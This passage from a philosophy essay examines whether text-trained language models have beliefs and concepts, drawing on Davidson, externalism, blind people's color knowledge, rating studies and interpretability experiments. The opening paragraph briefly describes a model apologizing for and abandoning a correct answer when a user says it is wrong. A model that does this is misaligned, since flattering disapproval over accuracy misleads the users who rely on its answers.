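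How a model responds to correction is more revealing. If a user writes "No, that's wrong" after a correct answer, and the model apologizes and changes the answer, it is in the same position as the child who makes a different sound after hearing "No, that's a bull." If it defends its correct answers and gives up its wrong ones when the user explains the mistake, it is at least responding to reasons and not just to disapproval. A defender of Davidson could still say, as with the chimpanzees and the stone, that the model considers only the subject matter and not its own beliefs.

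The AI researcher Murray Shanahan has argued that a belief about the world we share must be one the believer can update in light of evidence from that world. Cappelen and Dever reply that being told something is a way of getting evidence, and that ChatGPT did update when they told it about the marble. A critic might object that people can also check what they hear by looking in the bag. Cappelen and Dever answer that having several sources of evidence is not especially important, because someone who doubts one report can seek another. Seeking another report can help when reports disagree, which is how jurors can catch a lying witness without having seen the crime. But if every report contains the same error, further reports will only confirm it. Someone who can look could still discover the error, while a text-trained model has only the reports. So the model can plausibly distinguish what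 one person says from what others say, but whether it can distinguish what everyone says from what is true remains in dispute.

### A history at second hand

A text-trained model, unlike the copy in the swamp, owes its abilities to a long process of learning. Davidson would ask whether it is the right kind of process. He said that a thought about stars, squid or sawdust must trace back causally to "appropriate samples". The model's use of "squid" traces back to squid through the fishermen and biologists who wrote about them.

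The cogs example can even support the model. If all the writers had grown up among cogs, their text might have been exactly the same, but the word "dog" in it would have applied to cogs. So the words in the text have the kind of connection to things that Davidson's example was about. He also accepted that people can think about things they have never encountered, since he required direct causal contact only in "the most basic cases". A woman who has never seen a squid can think about squid, but she has seen fish, water and things that move. Davidson would say that her second-hand words depend on words she learned first-hand, with the things in front of her, and that a text-trained model has no first-hand words. By his standard, it has the wrong kind of history. To reject this conclusion, one has to deny that anyone needs first-hand words, and the cogs example doesn't settle whether they do.

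The last condition is a shared world. A text-trained model can't look at a dog that its user is looking at, so the two can't triangulate on it. But they can triangulate on text, a case Davidson didn't discuss. If someone pastes in a poem and the model replies that the third line repeats a word from the first, both are responding to the same lines, and the user can check the claim. Davidson also counted letters as a form of acquaintance, since he wrote that you don't know a person you have never "seen or talked to or corresponded with". By his standards, then, a text-trained model comes closer to having thoughts about the wording of a poem, or about the person writing to it, than about dogs.

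So a text-trained model plausibly has the connections between beliefs that Davidson required, but it mostly lacks the history and the shared world. Whether it grasps error is disputed. On his account, producing fluent sentences isn't sufficient for thought, even though language is necessary for it. He also held that language requires thought, so if the model means nothing by its sentences, it has no language in his sense either.

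### Do the words refer?

Regardless of what a model thinks, people can ask whether its words are about anything. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare two cases. In the first, ants crawling through sand happen to leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence as a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

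Mandelkern and Linzen use an example to explain externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends on things outside the speaker's head. Luke knows of Peano only from one mistaken sentence he read, and everything of substance he believes about Peano is really true of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name leads back to Peano. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but they still refer to elms when they say "elm". A model trained on the sentence Luke read has received a word with the same history. If the model counts as part of the community, its word refers to Peano too, despite its lack of experience.

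Mandelkern and Linzen think models look more like Luke than like the ants, but they don't claim to have settled whether models belong to the speech community. They also set aside whether the model itself, as opposed to its words, refers to anything. That was Davidson's question, so he could accept their conclusion about words. He never denied that the word "Turin" on a printed timetable refers to Turin.

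One of Mandelkern and Linzen's thought experiments is harder to reconcile with Davidson's account. Izzy has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth, and his only contact with the outside is a screen that responds to his brainwaves and displays text. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Mandelkern and Linzen expect most people to say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano. It does seem wrong to say that he means nothing. But we naturally imagine Izzy as frustrated and eager to leave, with human needs and feelings, so the intuition may not extend to a system that lacks them.

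In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever proposed a version of externalism that doesn't require the user of a word to have any attitudes. In this version, "Turin" refers to Turin because the city is the main causal source of the information the system received under that name. They have since reversed the order of argument. In *Going Whole Hog*, they start from the observation that ChatGPT tells people that Paris is the capital of France, and conclude that it must meet whatever conditions talking about Paris requires. They think billions of real exchanges in which people find that it understands them are much stronger evidence than intuitions about imaginary cases.

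Nobody waits for a theory of reference before accepting that other people can talk about Paris. Davidson could explain that we are entitled to accept this because we know people's general history. But ChatGPT's users are in the position of Turing's interrogator, with more time and more questions. However many users there are, they still can't see how its words connect with things.

### The argument that the outputs are meaningless

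Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model's outputs mean nothing, because meaning requires a speaker's intentions and models have none of the right kind. They imagine Sita, who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means one. Most people would still judge that what Sita said is false. So her intention determines what she said, even when her listeners understand her differently. They extend the point to unambiguous words. Any string of marks could mean anything in some possible language, so something has to link the speaker to one particular language.

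They reply to the externalists that even borrowing a name requires an intention. The philosopher Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, gave the example of hearing the name "Napoleon" and deciding to give it to a pet aardvark. The pet's name comes from the emperor's but does not refer to him. The intention need not be conscious, so children can have it. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists in the animal concept having led her to speak.

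Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this much. Software first breaks text into short pieces called tokens and gives each a number, and "bat" gets the same number whether it means the animal or the club. Training then rewards the model only for predicting tokens. In their view, readers supply the missing meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote the words. Someone who asks which mammals can fly takes "bat" in the model's answer to mean the animal because that makes the answer useful.

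The point about tokens is weaker than it looks. "Bat" starts out with the same number every time, but a transformer, the design behind most language models, adjusts its representation of each token to fit the surrounding ones. "Bat" therefore gets a different representation next to "cave" than next to "cricket", and the difference affects what the model writes next. This resembles their own description of Sita's intention. Training a system to predict tokens also doesn't imply that its internal states can only be about tokens. Evolution shaped human brains by rewarding survival and reproduction, yet people think about cricket. The remaining objection, that nothing connects these states with actual bats, repeats Davidson's demand for a history and adds no new argument about intentions.

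Those who think that models' words refer disagree about how. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models inherit the reference of names from the people who wrote their training text. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, replies that training uses the text only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy. Wheeler thinks the words refer because designers built the model to give true answers. A thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth in the same way, although it has no intentions.

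Davidson could agree with this, because the thermostat gets its meaning from someone else. Wheeler also borrows Davidson's swamp example, saying that an accidental duplicate of a language model would state no truths. But *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* goes further and credits models with a "virtual shared world", in which statistics about text make up for their lack of access to the real one. Davidson required two observers to face an object that could prove either of them wrong. A picture of the world derived from what people have written can show that one writer disagrees with the rest, but it provides no independent way to check whether they are all wrong.

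### Images, tools and correction

Many current models are no longer trained only on text. Developers also train them on images, connect them to search engines and other programs, and use people's judgments to adjust their answers. Each of these changes bears on a different part of Davidson's account.

Training on photographs gives a model a more direct history with dogs. A dog caused the pattern of light in the photograph, someone who saw the photograph wrote the caption, and the model learned to connect the pattern with the caption. The computer with the camera, by contrast, responded correctly only because its engineers had set it up to. If all the photographs had been of cogs, by Davidson's reasoning the model's word "dog" would apply to cogs. He might object that a model can't walk round the dog in a photograph or see what it does next, but he never said how much contact was necessary.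 Images also give a model and its user something other than text to respond to together, such as a picture in which one of them sees a dog and the other a fox.

With tools, a model can find out that it was wrong without anyone telling it. Suppose it writes a short program that should print 12, runs it and gets 15. The result doesn't depend on what people usually write, and the user can run the program too and compare answers. This resembles Davidson's example of surprise, in which someone believes there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty. It has the same limitation, since the model could correct the program by thinking only about the program and not about its own belief. A robot controlled by such a model could look for the coin itself, which is much closer to the test Davidson wanted.

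Correction by people often provides little of the interaction with others that Davidson thought necessary for thought. When people rate a model's answers, further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. Davidson's octopus learned to tell V from W in the same way, and in both cases the standard of error belongs to the trainers rather than the learner. Correction during a conversation is more like teaching, especially if both sides can look at the same picture or run the same program. But it usually leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the next conversation starts without the lesson unless the system stores it. Davidson required that a thinker "must have learned a great deal" from its dealings with the world. A system that kept what it learned from such exchanges, and used it months later with other people and things, would satisfy much of that requirement even if its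 first lessons came from text.

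## Can a concept be learned from language alone?

People get many of their concepts from what others tell them. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, give the example of the Clabbert, an animal that J. K. Rowling invented. It lives in trees, looks something like a cross between a monkey and a frog, and has mottled green skin and short horns. From this description, a child could pick a Clabbert out of a row of drawings and guess that it climbs well. But as Kim and colleagues point out, the description arguably relies on the reader's past experience of monkeys, frogs and the color green.

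Davidson could accept all of this, since he required direct contact with things only in the most basic cases. The remaining question is whether there have to be any basic cases. Even if someone can learn any particular concept from language, it doesn't follow that someone could learn all of them that way, just as any one person in a queue could be behind somebody else, but not everyone in it can be.

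In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more Chinese words. *Language writ large* says that ChatGPT faces the same difficulty because it completely lacks the sensorimotor grounding that lets people connect words with things. But a text-trained model learns from much more than a dictionary, since its training text includes billions of sentences in which people describe, argue, plan and correct each other. Whether this can make up for having no first-hand concepts is partly an empirical question, and the closest human comparison is what people born blind know about color.

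### What blind people know about color

John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make a blind person understand color. Such a person might learn that marigolds are yellow but think "yellow" describes how the flowers feel to the touch.

Locke underestimated what people can learn by talking. Young blind children understand that physical objects have colors and thoughts don't, and that only the eyes can perceive color. Blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to green. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, notes that they can only have learned this through communication. According to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, blind and sighted adults also give virtually indistinguishable judgments about the similarity of visual words like "sparkle" and "glimpse".

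The psychologist Marina Bedny and her group at Johns Hopkins University have studied the strengths and gaps in blind people's knowledge of color. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021) found that people born blind were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same color and two cars to be different colors, and they gave similar reasons. The National Eye Institute (2021) presented the result as a challenge to Locke, because the blind participants understood why two bananas are likely to be the same color. They could also make such inferences about objects they had never heard of if they knew the object's category. Emma Barratt, writing about the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks this knowledge almost certainly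 comes from language.

The group's earlier study of animals shows how blind people may arrive at such knowledge. Kim and colleagues gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals, in braille or print, and asked them to sort the animals by shape, skin texture and color. The two groups sorted the animals similarly by shape (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement) and texture (0.77), but much less similarly by color (0.35). Sighted participants grouped swans, sheep and polar bears together as white, and pigs and flamingos together as pink. Blind participants did not form these groups, and they agreed with one another about color hardly more than with the sighted participants.

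If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on color, because the sighted participants found it the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers. They can't infer its color this way, since birds can be white like swans or black like crows.

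Blind people also seem to use color less, even when they know what color things are. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could accurately name the colors of fruits and vegetables but didn't sort them by color. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who lost their sight early in life also judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

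These differences don't show that blind people lack the concepts. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* reports that blind and sighted people also judge the similarity of birds differently. But it adds that sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on how animals look, while experts and people who live closer to nature rely more on behavior and habitat. An ornithologist who classifies crows differently from a city dweller still has the concept of a crow.

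### Other senses and a body

Blind people learn about color using many concepts they acquired in other ways, so their case does not show that a text-trained model could learn about everything from language alone. A woman born blind has held bananas, peeled them, smelled them and noticed when they were overripe. She knows what a surface is, and how two things can be alike in one respect and different in another. When somebody tells her that bananas are yellow and turn brown, she can connect the new words with things she has handled. *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025) notes that blind people, unlike language models, have touch and hearing.

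Blind people's knowledge of how colors relate to each other seems to be largely linguistic, even though much of the knowledge they connect it with isn't. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes a brain-imaging experiment in which people judged the similarity of colors. A part of the visual cortex tracked how similar the colors were in sighted participants, while regions related to language did so in blind participants. This result counts against the view that blind people understand color itself through their other senses, as in Locke's example of a blind man who thought that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

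No human being has ever learned a language without perceiving any of the things it is about. Even Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, learned the word "water" when her teacher spelled it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Human cases therefore can't settle whether someone could learn a language without such perception. The case of color shows that language can supply a person's concepts in one domain, including knowledge of why things have the colors they do, when perception has supplied concepts in others.

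Models also learn from far more text than blind people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 20,000 years to read. People too can learn from which words occur together, as Ciaccio and Rinaldi point out in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* (2025), but not from that much text. A model can therefore pick up arbitrary facts that blind people may never hear, such as what color a skunk is. Almost all of the text models train on comes from people who could perceive what they were writing about, so a learner that gets every concept from language still depends on others who got some of theirs through perception.

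### Comparing models' ratings with people's

Early work on models concentrated on color. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-trained models' representations of color words with a map of colors based on human perception. The models tended to place words for similar colors close together, and the match with the map was better for warm colors than cool ones. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) cites this as evidence that models can recover aspects of color perception from text alone. But color is a narrow test, and people often write about which colors resemble each other.

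Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested about 4,400 words, from "flower" to "justice". They used ratings from two large surveys, one with 829 participants and the other with 3,500, each of whom rated only some of the words. The ratings covered 18 scales:

- Seven scales did not ask about any particular sense or movement. They included how pleasant the thing is, how exciting, how large and how easy to imagine.
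- Six asked how strongly people experience it through sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste and sensations inside the body.
- Five asked how much people experience it by acting with a part of the body, such as the hands or the feet.

The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, but had to reword them because the models kept replying that they had no body. They asked how strongly human beings experience a flower by smelling, instead of how strongly the model does.

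People disagree about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues tested whether each model resembled individual people less than people resemble each other. On the seven general scales, they found no evidence of this for GPT-4. The same was true of GPT-3.5 on four of these scales and of PaLM on two. GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned from text alone, did not match people on any of the 11 scales for the senses and movement. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, matched people on four of the six sensory scales and two of the five movement scales.

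Xu and colleagues then compared how similar words were to each other in the models' ratings and in people's. Pasta and roses both have a strong smell, for example, but pasta is more like noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. They treated each word's ratings as a point in space, measured the distances between the points, and checked whether the same words were close together in a model's ratings and a person's. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation with people was about 0.40 on the general scales, 0.39 on the sensory scales and 0.19 on the movement scales. For the Google models, it was about 0.31 on the general scales and below 0.10 on both of the others.

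The paper describes the overall pattern as a decline from general features to sensory ones and then to movement. But on the second measure, the OpenAI models had trouble mainly with movement, while the Google models had about as much trouble with the senses as with movement. So the results don't reveal a fixed limit on what text can teach about the senses.

Xu and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about how their bodies move when they do something, in which case text that described movement more often would help. Or understanding movement may depend more on having a body, in which case more such text wouldn't help. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

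### Missing knowledge or a bad answer?

Xu and colleagues also argue that training on images helps. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to sight in people's ratings. The relation to sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and about 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But the newer models differ from the older ones in many other ways, and companies publish little about how they train them. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3, a later model that works only with text, performed about as well as GPT-4, which suggests that something other than images could explain part of GPT-4's advantage.

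*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* reports another comparison, using a task about words for sensory qualities. Models trained on images and text did no better than their text-only counterparts, and sometimes did worse. BERT, a text-only model from 2018, had the best score, 72%.

There is also a question about what the ratings measure. A model could know a great deal about how people experience flowers and still be bad at turning it into a number from 0 to 5. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tested this in effect by giving GPT-4o-mini further training on human ratings of 2,358 words. They then asked it about 1,572 other words. Before this training, the model's arrangement of the new words had a correlation of 0.19 with people's, and afterwards 0.72. (They compared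 the model with average ratings, so their numbers are not comparable with those of Xu and colleagues.)

The extra training gave the model no new senses and included no ratings for the test words, so the model must have used what it already knew about those words. Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses and the English test also covered movement. Memorization alone would be a poor explanation for that result. The models in the earlier studies probably had much of the information that seemed to be missing, but didn't use it well when asked for a rating.

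This conclusion has limits. GPT-4o-mini can process images, so it was not trained on text alone, although before the extra training its ratings for sight did not correlate positively with people's. The extra training was also another kind of testimony, because the human ratings were reports of what people experience. And it worked only in a particular format. When Wu and colleagues instead trained the model on multiple-choice questions about perception, its ratings hardly improved.

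*The Grounding Gap* suggests that more recent models still have information that they don't use as people do. The study repeated two experiments in which people list whatever properties come to mind for abstract nouns. People's lists draw on the senses, feelings and social life, and in this the 21 models tested differed from people by a large and consistent margin. The difference was smaller when the models only had to give ratings. The study also found features related to the senses, inner states and social life inside Google's Gemma models. In this respect, the models resemble the blind participants who could say what color a vegetable was but didn't sort vegetables by color.

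### Structure, reference and recognition

When people ask whether a model has the concept of a banana, they may be asking about structure, reference or recognition. Structure is knowing how bananas relate to other things, for example that they are more like plantains than pencils and that they bruise if you drop them. Reference means that the model's word "banana" is about bananas. Recognition is the ability to identify a banana on encountering one.

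The studies of models described above are all about structure. They give good evidence that a learner can get much of it from text, including a fair amount about how things look, sound and feel. Models fall short mostly in the detail and in how readily they use what they have learned. An inferentialist, who holds that a concept gets its content from its role in reasoning, should find these results impressive.

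None of these studies could show that a model's words refer to anything. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if the representations of grounded and ungrounded systems do not measurably differ, there is little basis for claiming that grounding matters. That is reasonable if the question is whether a model can explain how people behave. But people who had grown up among Davidson's cogs could have given the same ratings for "dog" as we do, so a close match with human ratings cannot show whether a model's word "dog" refers to dogs, to cogs or to neither. Whether a model's words refer at all depends on whether it can borrow their reference from the people who wrote its training text, which is the question disputed earlier.

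A text-trained model can't recognize a banana, because nobody can show it one. If a user describes something long, curved and yellow that you peel before eating, the model will answer "banana", but it is relying on what the user saw. The model can recognize things made of text, such as a limerick or a sentence in Portuguese, and it also has much of the structure of those concepts.

Requiring recognition for every concept would be too strict. A woman born blind can't recognize yellow, but she can reason about it, and it seems absurd to deny that she is talking about yellow when she asks whether the bananas are ripe. *Emulating sensation by bridging neuromorphic computing and multisensory integration* describes five children, aged 8 to 17, who had seen little or nothing before treatment gave them sight. After treatment, they could tell objects apart by looking but couldn't connect what they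 saw with what they knew by touch. They had concepts of the shapes before they could recognize the shapes by sight.

But the children could recognize the shapes by touch, and the blind woman can recognize bananas. So someone who thinks recognition is important could require only that each concept connect, perhaps through many others, with something the thinker can recognize. The blind woman's concept of yellow meets this condition. A text-trained model's concept of a banana connects only with words and other things made of text. Whether that is enough is the same question that arose about basic cases, and comparing ratings won't answer it.

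A closer test is to give a text-trained model something like sight and see how much it still has to learn. In 2022 Jack Merullo and colleagues took a language model trained only on text and, without changing it, connected it to a separate image-processing program. The connection was a simple mathematical mapping, which they trained on captioned pictures. The language model could then describe new pictures. The mapping was too simple to contain much knowledge of dogs or bananas, so the language model and the image program must already have organized such things in similar ways. Connecting the two still required captioned pictures, much as the newly sighted children had to learn which sights went with which shapes, although the children had already felt the shapes and the language model had only read about dogs.

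## What do the defenders of animal thought imply for text-trained models?

If a dog can believe that a cat is up a tree, belief doesn't require language. That leaves open whether language is enough for belief. Courts convict many people who never confessed, but this doesn't tell us whether a confession alone is enough to convict. Davidson's critics could therefore be right about every animal without settling whether text-trained models have beliefs.

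The defenders' reasons are more useful here than their conclusion. Anyone who credits a dog with beliefs has some idea of what makes a state of the dog a belief, and can check whether a model has states like that. The defenders have also given up one reason for excluding models, since Carruthers, Searle and Tye argue that a creature can revise its beliefs without knowing what a belief is. If a dog doesn't need the concept of belief to have beliefs, neither does a model, so the model's doubtful grasp of error no longer counts against it. It might still count against the model that it doesn't see anything, go anywhere or get hungry. Allen recommended comparing animals and computers in this way, without starting from a definition that rules either of them out.

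### A state that does the work of a belief

Fodor, Carruthers and others identify a belief by the role it plays, along with desires, in leading from perception to action. Stich agreed that dogs have states that play this role. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the view common-sense functionalism. In the version it describes, the belief of Malcolm's dog is a brain state with separate parts for the cat, the tree and the relation between them, much like a sentence. We predict animals' behavior well by assuming they have such states, which defenders of the view take as a good but not conclusive reason to think they do.

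The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected that, on this view, we make a bold guess about the dog's brain whenever we say what the dog believes, and we don't seem to be doing that. With models, researchers can do better than guess, because they can examine and change a model's internal states. The philosopher David Chalmers reviews ways of doing this in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. He argues that researchers need to know which propositions a system represents, as well as which concepts are active. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know whether the system takes a proposition to be true or aims to make it true.

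One of the clearest results he discusses comes from a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on written lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board. They then trained simple programs, called probes, to work out from the network's internal activity which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. The probes did this well, but a probe can pick up a pattern that the network doesn't use. So the researchers also altered the activity, replacing the pattern for a black piece on a certain square with the pattern for a white one. The network then made moves that suited the altered board.

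The network's state has much in common with a belief. It comes from what the network has taken in, represents the position on the board, and guides what the network does next. Chalmers is willing to say that the network in effect has propositional attitudes about the pieces.

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried something similar with a general language model called GPT-J. They found the part of the network that mattered most when it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and adjusted it to produce "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, so the change had spread to related answers. But it hadn't spread very far. In later tests, the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower. Someone who believed that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences easily. The edit therefore looks more like a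 change to a habit with certain words than to a belief about the tower, at least in this fairly old model.

The results also bear on the generality constraint, which Elisabeth Camp used to argue that few animals have states as structured as functionalists suppose. A language model can write both that a dog is chasing a cat and that a cat is chasing a dog, but GPT-J's trouble with Rome suggests that a model's internal states may not recombine as freely as its words. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2024. Their probes picked out the names and countries in a short text, then detected which name the model had connected with which country, for example that Greg lives in Italy.

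Desires are harder to find in text-trained models than beliefs. Chalmers notes that probes and similar methods have been applied to states that resemble beliefs, and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Nothing in the Othello experiment suggests that the network wanted to win. A functionalist could say that a model which gives travel advice aims to help the traveller, and that writing an answer is an action. But the dog's desire for the cat explains many kinds of behaviour, such as chasing, waiting and barking, while a text-trained model can only write. On the functionalist view, then, text-trained models have states that play part of the role of a belief. Starzak and Newen, who look for flexible use of information and think that it comes in degrees, could be more generous, since a model combines information about far more subjects than a rat in a maze does.

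### What the state is about

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske argued that a state's history can explain how it is about something, and how it can be wrong, without anyone to interpret it. On a view like Millikan's, the state that makes a frog snap at small, dark, moving things is about food because the mechanism behind it survived by getting frogs fed. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet, the state is false. Dretske thought that learning could do the same within a single lifetime, as when a rat learns to press a bar whenever it hears a tone. A chimpanzee has both an evolutionary history and a learning history with figs.

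Davidson also thought history matters, but he required a history that includes other speakers. Millikan and Dretske don't require other speakers, so animals have no special difficulty meeting their condition.

A text-trained model has a history too, since training keeps the settings that help it predict text, but it is hard to say what the surviving states are for. In the Othello case this is fairly easy. The list of moves fixes where the pieces are, so a state helps the network predict the next move because it matches the board. A state that leads a model to write that Paris is the capital of France helped because people had written "Paris" after such words. Training would have favored a mistake just as much if they had all made it, as with the myth about Napoleon's height. The frog's case is different, because its ancestors could not have survived by snapping only at pellets.

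A defender of models can answer that people generally write "Paris" because Paris is the capital, so the fact partly explains why the model's state was useful. Similarly, when children learn capitals at school, the teacher marks answers against a textbook, and we don't conclude that the children's beliefs are about textbooks. But a text-trained model has only its training text, while a child can also find things out by looking and has abilities that evolution selected for how well they tracked the world.

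In 2023 Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière proposed that some models have the right kind of history after all, particularly those that developers have adjusted using people's judgments of their answers. They also argued that a model needs neither images nor a body for this. If people reward true answers, a state that matches the facts can survive because it matches them. Chalmers makes a related point but adds that this training rewards truth only imperfectly. People sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood. That isn't a serious problem for a theory like Millikan's, since the mechanism behind a frog's snap has the job of catching food even though the frog often misses its fly. It would become serious if people rewarded answers mainly for sounding right.

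Chalmers says that some theories of this general sort assign content to a state by what it carries information about, and others by what it is used for. He reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy, and use often leaves several possible contents open. The choice matters a great deal for text-trained models because their states most directly carry information about text, and the case for saying they are about Paris depends on how the text came about and what people do with the models' answers.

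### Predicting what a model will do

Daniel Dennett asked less of a believer. He held that to have beliefs is to behave in ways that others can predict well by assuming that one is rational and has those beliefs. The brain needn't contain anything that corresponds to each belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs on this view to centers of gravity, which engineers use in calculations without expecting to find one when they take a bridge apart. Since we usefully predict much of what animals do in this way, they are believers. (Dennett's position may not have been quite so simple. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, cite a book of his from 1996 as a defense of the view that belief requires language.)

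In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (September 2026), Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder test whether such predictions work for models. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. Some cases described a patient, and the model had to judge whether to test for chronic kidney disease. Others came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolf among them. In the rest, the model read about a social science experiment and predicted which of two conditions would have the higher average result.

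Smolin and Wilder asked about each case in 16 ways. In three prompts, they asked how likely something was, for example that a certain player was the werewolf. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, and most of these included a rule or stakes. The rule might be to act if the probability was above a third. The stakes might be a bet that gained two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Anyone who cared only about the average result would also take that bet only if the probability was above a third.

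They then assumed that all of the model's answers to a case depended on a single number between 0 and 1, its degree of belief. They estimated this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. A complicated enough formula could fit any behavior to a single number, so they used simple formulas. In the formulas for decisions, a higher degree of belief always had to make the corresponding choice more likely.

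For highly capable models, the predictions ranked two cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. They accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Smolin and Wilder also fitted their formula without one of the three areas and one of the ways of describing the stakes, then tested it on what they had left out, and the best models remained predictable. Adding a second number to represent another belief or disposition didn't noticeably improve the predictions. Asking the best models for a probability was over 90% as good as estimating the number from all the other answers.

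Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to act when a choice was presented as a bet than when an equivalent choice was presented as a rule. This effect was mostly absent in the strongest models.

By Dennett's standard, these results are good evidence that capable models have beliefs about such matters. In one respect they are better than the evidence about apes, because researchers cannot ask a chimpanzee the same question in 16 ways. Some of the models, such as Google's Gemma 3, were not strictly text-trained because they had also learned from images, but the test used only text.

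Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their findings and still deny that models believe anything. Critics of Dennett have long complained that his standard would give beliefs to thermostats and laptops, and a similar complaint could be made here. A calculator that worked out a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with whatever threshold the user entered would do extremely well on the kidney cases, and there really would be one number behind its answers. But with the models, the same system also dealt with werewolves and experiments, and Dennett could say that this breadth is why it makes sense to ascribe beliefs to them and hardly any sense to ascribe them to the calculator.

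Another doubt is about where the model's aims came from. A hungry chimpanzee wants food without being told to, but in many of the prompts the researchers told the model how bad each kind of mistake would be, and it adopted those priorities for a single answer. A critic could say that the study measures how well models follow instructions about what to want. But a doctor who follows a hospital's rules about when to order a test also acts on priorities that somebody else set, and nobody concludes that she has no beliefs about her patients. At most, the model's use of priorities it was given shows that it may lack desires of its own.

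### Patterns that last

Andrews and Radenovic defend animal belief without assuming that a believer has inner representations. They draw on philosophers who hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, and perhaps to feel, in certain ways. Ruth Barcan Marcus held that someone believes that something is so if, given her desires, needs and circumstances, she is disposed to act as if it were so. Eric Schwitzgebel holds that a believer must fit closely enough with the pattern of dispositions people associate with the belief. A man who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so, offer some to his guests and be surprised to find the fridge empty. He needn't do all of this, since he might say nothing in order to keep the beer for himself.

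When Fido believes there is a bone in the yard, the pattern might include digging there when he is hungry, salivating as he digs, and being surprised if he finds nothing. Andrews and Radenovic think researchers have to study dogs to learn what belongs in the pattern for dogs, which will differ from the pattern for people.

Marcus's version is hard for a text-trained model to satisfy, since it has no obvious needs and can't open a fridge. Schwitzgebel's version is easier to satisfy. If a user writes that there is beer in the fridge, the model can suggest offering some to the guests, answer questions about where the beer is, and correct somebody who has it wrong. The model presumably feels nothing when the fridge turns out to be empty, but a dog also lacks part of the human pattern, since it can't say where the beer is. If dogs can have a pattern of their own, perhaps models can too. But if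 we defined the pattern for models by listing whatever they do, they could never fail to match it. Fido's digging, salivating and surprise make sense together because he wants to eat the bone. It is less clear what would connect the behaviors in a model's pattern.

Schwitzgebel also allows for cases in between. Geraldine says that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, but she also says that nouns ending in "ista" can be masculine, and she uses them correctly. Schwitzgebel thinks that she sort of believes her claim about nouns ending in "a", and that once we know everything she is disposed to do and feel, there is no further fact to discover about whether she believes it. Chalmers suggests treating some language models the same way. If a model gives the same wrong answer however people ask, it has a false belief. If its answer varies with the prompt, it might be in between, or believe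 one thing in one context and something else in another.

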